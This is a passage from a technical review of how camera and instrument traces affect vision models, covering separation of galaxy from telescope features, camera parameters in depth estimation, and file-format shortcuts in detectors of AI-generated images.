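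A linear probe can undo an invertible linear layer by giving more weight to whatever the layer has shrunk. A lower probe score therefore means that either the layer erased some information almost completely or the new probe failed to find the right weights. Distraction is better evidence than probe scores because nearest-neighbour voting uses the features as the layer scales them.

The large encoders recognised ImageNet objects as well as before or slightly better, while the ResNet50 in the table lost 1 point. On ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the layer helped most with the encoders that were most sensitive to camera traces, but it sometimes hurt less sensitive ones such as DINOv2. DINOv2 had little camera dependence to remove, so the layer may have removed useful detail instead. The first term of the loss hardly mattered for a linear layer, but it was essential for a more flexible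 network, which could otherwise discard much more of the scene.

### The same galaxy through two telescopes

Pictures of the same object from several instruments can show a network how the lens and sensor affect an image, whereas re-saving a file can only show it the effects of compression. ScanGen and SPECTRA already use such pictures in pathology. Mercader-Perez and colleagues went further, with a model that separates information about the object from information about the instrument and keeps both. They used two sky surveys that have about 100,000 galaxies in common. Hyper Suprime-Cam (HSC) is sharper and records fainter light, while Legacy covers about 17 times as much of the sky.

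Each training example is a triplet, made up of a target image and the inputs to two encoders. If the target is HSC's picture of galaxy A, the galaxy encoder receives Legacy's picture of A, and the instrument encoder receives HSC's pictures of up to five other galaxies. A decoder then has to generate the target from the two encoders' outputs. Because neither encoder receives the target, the decoder has to get A's shape and colours from the galaxy encoder and HSC's noise and blur from the instrument encoder.

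The decoder learns by flow matching, a way of turning random noise into a picture. Training mixes noise *x*₀ with the target *x*,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x,$$

and the decoder has to predict the difference *x* − *x*₀ from the mixture and the encoders' outputs. If a pixel is 0.2 in the noise and 1.0 in the target, it is 0.4 a quarter of the way along, and the correct prediction is 0.8. To generate a new picture, the decoder starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions in small steps.

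The choice of the five other galaxies matters because blur and exposure vary across the sky, so the researchers used the target's nearest neighbours. They measured how well a small network could predict various properties from the encoders' features, using R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. When they used random galaxies instead of neighbours, the instrument encoder's score for the depth of the Legacy images (how faint an object they can show) fell from 0.68 to 0.20.

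| Property | Galaxy encoder | Instrument encoder | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redshift (how far expansion has stretched the light) | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mass of the galaxy's stars | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Depth of the Legacy images | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Blur in the Legacy images | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

The separation is incomplete. Mercader-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that the instrument encoder retains information about redshift, stellar mass and shape, and that they can't say how much of this is unavoidable. Some overlap is natural, because redshift and the telescope both affect a galaxy's apparent brightness and size. An untrained network scored almost as high on redshift and mass, so training added little of this information but didn't remove it either.

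The galaxy encoder also holds some information about blur. The researchers point out that a network can predict one survey's blur from the other survey's images with a score of 0.31, so some of this information is shared by both surveys. That makes a leak of instrument information less likely but doesn't rule it out.

An intervention gives stronger evidence that the decoder uses each part as intended. Replacing the instrument features for an HSC picture with those from another part of the sky hardly changed the error in the galaxy's appearance (0.058 to 0.060), but it made the noise in the output resemble the noise from the other location. The output noise's correlation with the noise in the galaxy's own photograph fell from 0.99 to −0.03, and its correlation with the noise from the other location rose from −0.11 to 0.89.

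For the outlier test, the researchers estimated how common each galaxy's features were and looked at the twelve least common pictures. Several of the twelve from AION-1, an earlier galaxy model that doesn't separate galaxy from instrument, showed saturated pixels, coloured bands or heavy noise. The galaxy encoder's twelve had no such visible faults. This is a useful demonstration, but twelve pictures judged by eye can't show how often the method would miss a rare galaxy.

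The method needs overlapping observations, though perhaps not many. With 1,000 matched galaxies, it achieved 81% of the full improvement over an untrained encoder in predicting galaxy properties, but only 27% to 34% of the improvement for instrument properties. It has been tried only on surveys with similar colour bands. The decoder can generate an HSC-like picture from a Legacy one, but any detail Legacy didn't record is a guess.

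### What a stricter separation loses

An earlier method, called contrastive training, teaches a model to give similar features to related observations and doesn't generate pictures. *Causal Foundation Models* (Audenaert, Muthukrishna and colleagues, 2025) applied it to simulated records of the brightness of 2,000 stars over time, with 17 instrument settings. One encoder learned to give similar features to the same star under different settings, and the other to different stars under the same setting. The star features predicted a property of the star as well as an ordinary model trained on ten times as many labelled examples. Here too, the instrument features contained some information about the star.

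Contrastive training tends to keep only what all the instruments can record. If the HSC image shows a galaxy's spiral arms and the Legacy image shows a smooth blur, an encoder can give the two images identical features only by leaving out the arms.

Mercader-Perez and colleagues tested this by training their own encoders with a contrastive loss. HSC images should be better than Legacy ones for estimating a galaxy's shape and mass. Using HSC raised the scores for stellar mass and one measure of shape by 0.028 and 0.026 with the generative method, but by only 0.005 and 0.007 with the contrastive method. A decoder trained on the contrastive features also had a 25.5% higher error. Audenaert and colleagues also required their model to reconstruct the input. This comparison left out that requirement, so their full method might retain more detail.

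But contrastive training separated the instrument from the galaxy more cleanly. Its instrument features were better at predicting all five instrument properties tested. Its galaxy features contained almost no information about the depth of the Legacy images, with a score of about −0.01 compared with 0.17 for the generative method. So the better choice depends on whether leftover information about the instrument or lost detail would do more harm.

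### Telling the model about its camera

Ignoring the camera is the wrong aim when the answer depends on it. An object of height *H* at distance *Z* covers

$$h = \frac{fH}{Z}$$

pixels, where *f* is the focal length measured in pixels. A car 1.5 metres high covers 150 pixels if it is 10 metres away and *f* is 1,000, but also if it is 20 metres away and *f* is 2,000. No amount of augmentation will reveal which is true, but knowing *f* will.

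Facil, Ummenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *CAM-Convs*, supplied this information as extra maps alongside the network's features. One of the maps gives the horizontal angle at which each pixel's light entered the camera,

$$\text{angle} = \arctan\frac{u - c_x}{f},$$

where *u* is the pixel's column and *c<sub>x</sub>* is the column at the optical centre. A pixel 500 columns from the centre has an angle of about 27 degrees if *f* is 1,000 and 14 degrees if *f* is 2,000.

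The images for the different virtual cameras come from the same 360-degree indoor photographs, which keeps the scenes the same. The table gives depth errors for networks without the extra maps, tested at two focal lengths.

| Focal lengths in training | Tested at 64 pixels | Tested at 72 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the test | 0.38 m | 0.40 m |
| 128 | 0.57 m | 0.56 m |
| 72 and 128, without correction | 0.86 m | 0.89 m |
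| 72 and 128, with depths rescaled for focal length | 0.39 m | 0.40 m |

Training on images from several cameras usually helps object recognition, but in this depth-estimation experiment it more than doubled the error, even at a focal length that was in the training data. The network had to predict different distances for objects of the same apparent size, with no information to explain the difference. Rescaling the depths for focal length fixed this, but it works only if all the cameras have pixels of the same size.

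The extra maps don't have this restriction. On a new camera with a larger sensor and a wider view, the network with the maps had an error of 0.29 metres, compared with 0.44 without them. A network trained on that camera had an error of 0.31 metres, although its relative error was slightly lower (16.3%, against 17.7% for the network with the maps).

According to *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), some current depth models convert every picture to match a standard camera, while others estimate the focal length or other camera parameters from the picture itself. In *IntriAdapt*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested on ten datasets what three recent models gain from being given the true parameters.

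| Model | Average depth error, no parameters → true parameters | Pixels within 3% of the true depth |
|---|---|---|
| UniDepthV2 | 21.3% → 18.5% | 13.5% → 21.4% |
| MoGe2 | 15.3% → 13.1% | 14.9% → 22.8% |
| MapAnything | 27.4% → 27.5% | 7.0% → 8.8% |

Two of the models clearly improved, but MapAnything's average error did not. A model given the correct focal length can still produce a 3D shape that doesn't fit it, so Chen and colleagues use the camera parameters to check the output. These parameters determine the direction in which each pixel's point must lie. The method trains a small add-on, about 0.4% of the size of MoGe2's encoder, to reduce the angle between these directions and the predicted ones. This lowered MoGe2's error to 12.1% without any depth measurements. On video, a single adaptation that took about two minutes also improved results on new sequences from the same camera.

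A direction doesn't determine how far away a point is, so the method relies on what the model has already learned about depth. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the predicted points instead of the model, the directions could improve while the distances did not. On single images, overall scale improved, but depth became less accurate in other respects. With the overall scale corrected, MoGe2's depth error was 7.3% without the true parameters, 9.1% with them and 8.6% after adaptation. On video sequences, adaptation removed this loss of accuracy.

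The parameters also have to be right. Resizing a picture to half its width halves its focal length in pixels, so a model that uses the original value would place everything twice as far away. Focal length also doesn't describe noise, compression or colour. Even geometry becomes difficult with unusual lenses. *UniDAC* (Ganesan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that many methods developed for ordinary lenses struggle with fisheye and 360-degree cameras. Its own model represents every picture as part of a sphere, while *DepthMaster* (2026) cuts panoramas into overlapping ordinary views.

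### Is it a photograph or a JPEG?

Removing camera traces can also destroy evidence of whether an image is a photograph or generated, because a generated image never passed through a lens and sensor. *Self-Supervised AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) uses this difference by training a network on real photographs to predict their camera settings. One version of its detector then flags images whose features are unusual for photographs, so it needs no generated images for training.

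Stojnić and colleagues tested whether sensitivity to camera traces helps detect generated images. They used the ResNet50 networks trained with different links between JPEG setting and class, and labelled each image as real or generated according to its nearest neighbour. The network trained on untouched ImageNet averaged 57.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The networks trained with strong links were more sensitive to camera traces and did noticeably better.

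This may partly show that they were better at recognising file formats. The test followed an earlier one by Ojha and colleagues. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) report in *Fake or JPEG?* that the real images in that dataset are JPEG files and the generated ones are PNG files, which have no compression loss. If Stojnić and colleagues kept those formats, a network trained to notice JPEG settings would have had an advantage unrelated to how the images were made. Repeating the test with every image in the same format would show how much of the gain remains.

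Grommelt and colleagues found that other detectors do exploit this difference. In GenImage, a large public dataset, the real images are JPEGs from ImageNet and the generated ones are PNGs. When the researchers compressed the generated images, detectors trained on GenImage tended to classify them as real. Compression could have destroyed the signs of generation, so they also tested real, uncompressed photographs of faces, which have no such signs to destroy. One detector classified 80.5% of these as real. The share rose to 94.8% after light compression (quality 95) and 100% after strong compression (quality 60). The detector therefore treated JPEG marks as evidence of a real photograph.

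Randomly compressing the training images doesn't fully solve the problem. If half the images in each class are compressed this way, the real ones will have been compressed once or twice and the generated ones once or not at all, so an image with no compression marks is still always generated.

Grommelt and colleagues selected real images saved at quality 96, compressed the generated images to match, and used only real images of about the same size as the generated ones. Average accuracy across the dataset's eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for a ResNet50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another network, even though both trained on less than a quarter as many images. Accuracy fell in some cases where the size difference had been helping, such as when detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on images from Wukong, another generator with the same output size.

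The detectors also became more accurate on compressed images, though the gain shrank as compression got stronger. In an experiment that matched only the compression, accuracy rose from 53.9% to 67.2% on test images compressed at quality 95, but only from 50.6% to 55.1% at quality 60. Strong compression probably removes much of the real evidence as well.

The same problem still affects recent evaluations. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test collection in which the JPEG header alone reveals whether an image is real. The detectors failed on a second collection, made of screenshots, but it is unclear whether they had lost a compression cue or couldn't handle the new images. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), strong compression seemed to improve one detector because GenImage's real and generated images started in different formats. Correcting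 for this changed the conclusion about compression but not the ranking of the detectors.

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) saves every image with the same JPEG settings. This removes the difference in the final format, though real photographs may still carry marks of an earlier compression. *BIAS-ID* (2026) describes a wider shift towards matching real and generated training images from the start. One way is to pass each real photograph through part of an image generator, which produces a generated copy with the same content and size. But *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) warns that copies from a single generator don't contain the marks of all the others. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) notes that detectors can still learn shortcuts that nobody has identified.

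### When to remove, supply or keep camera information

A useful question is whether the correct answer would change if someone learned that a different camera had taken the same picture.

- **Naming a bird or diagnosing a tumour:** The answer should stay the same, so removing camera traces makes sense. The only reason to change it would be a habit of the people who collected the pictures, such as photographing herons with the large camera. Breaking that link in the training data is the safest first step, and augmentation or a correction layer can reduce what remains.
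- **Measuring distance or surface colour:** The answer should change, because the same pixels mean something different with another lens or sensor. The model needs the camera's parameters and enough varied cameras in training to learn how to use them.
- **Checking whether a photograph is genuine:** The traces are the evidence, so the model should keep them. Its training images still need matching formats and sizes, or it may learn how a dataset's owners saved their files.

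Some tasks need more than one of these. A tumour classifier should give the same diagnosis for a sharp scan and a slightly noisy one, but when noise hides the cells it should report that its diagnosis is uncertain. Removing every sign of noise would make such cases harder to notice. Metameric augmentation had a similar limit, since training can't restore a difference that the picture doesn't contain.

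Separate encoders for scene and instrument, like those of Mercader-Perez and colleagues, keep information about both available. A correction layer can do this with less training because the original encoder stays unchanged. A bird classifier can then use the corrected features, while a forensic tool uses the original ones from the same encoder.
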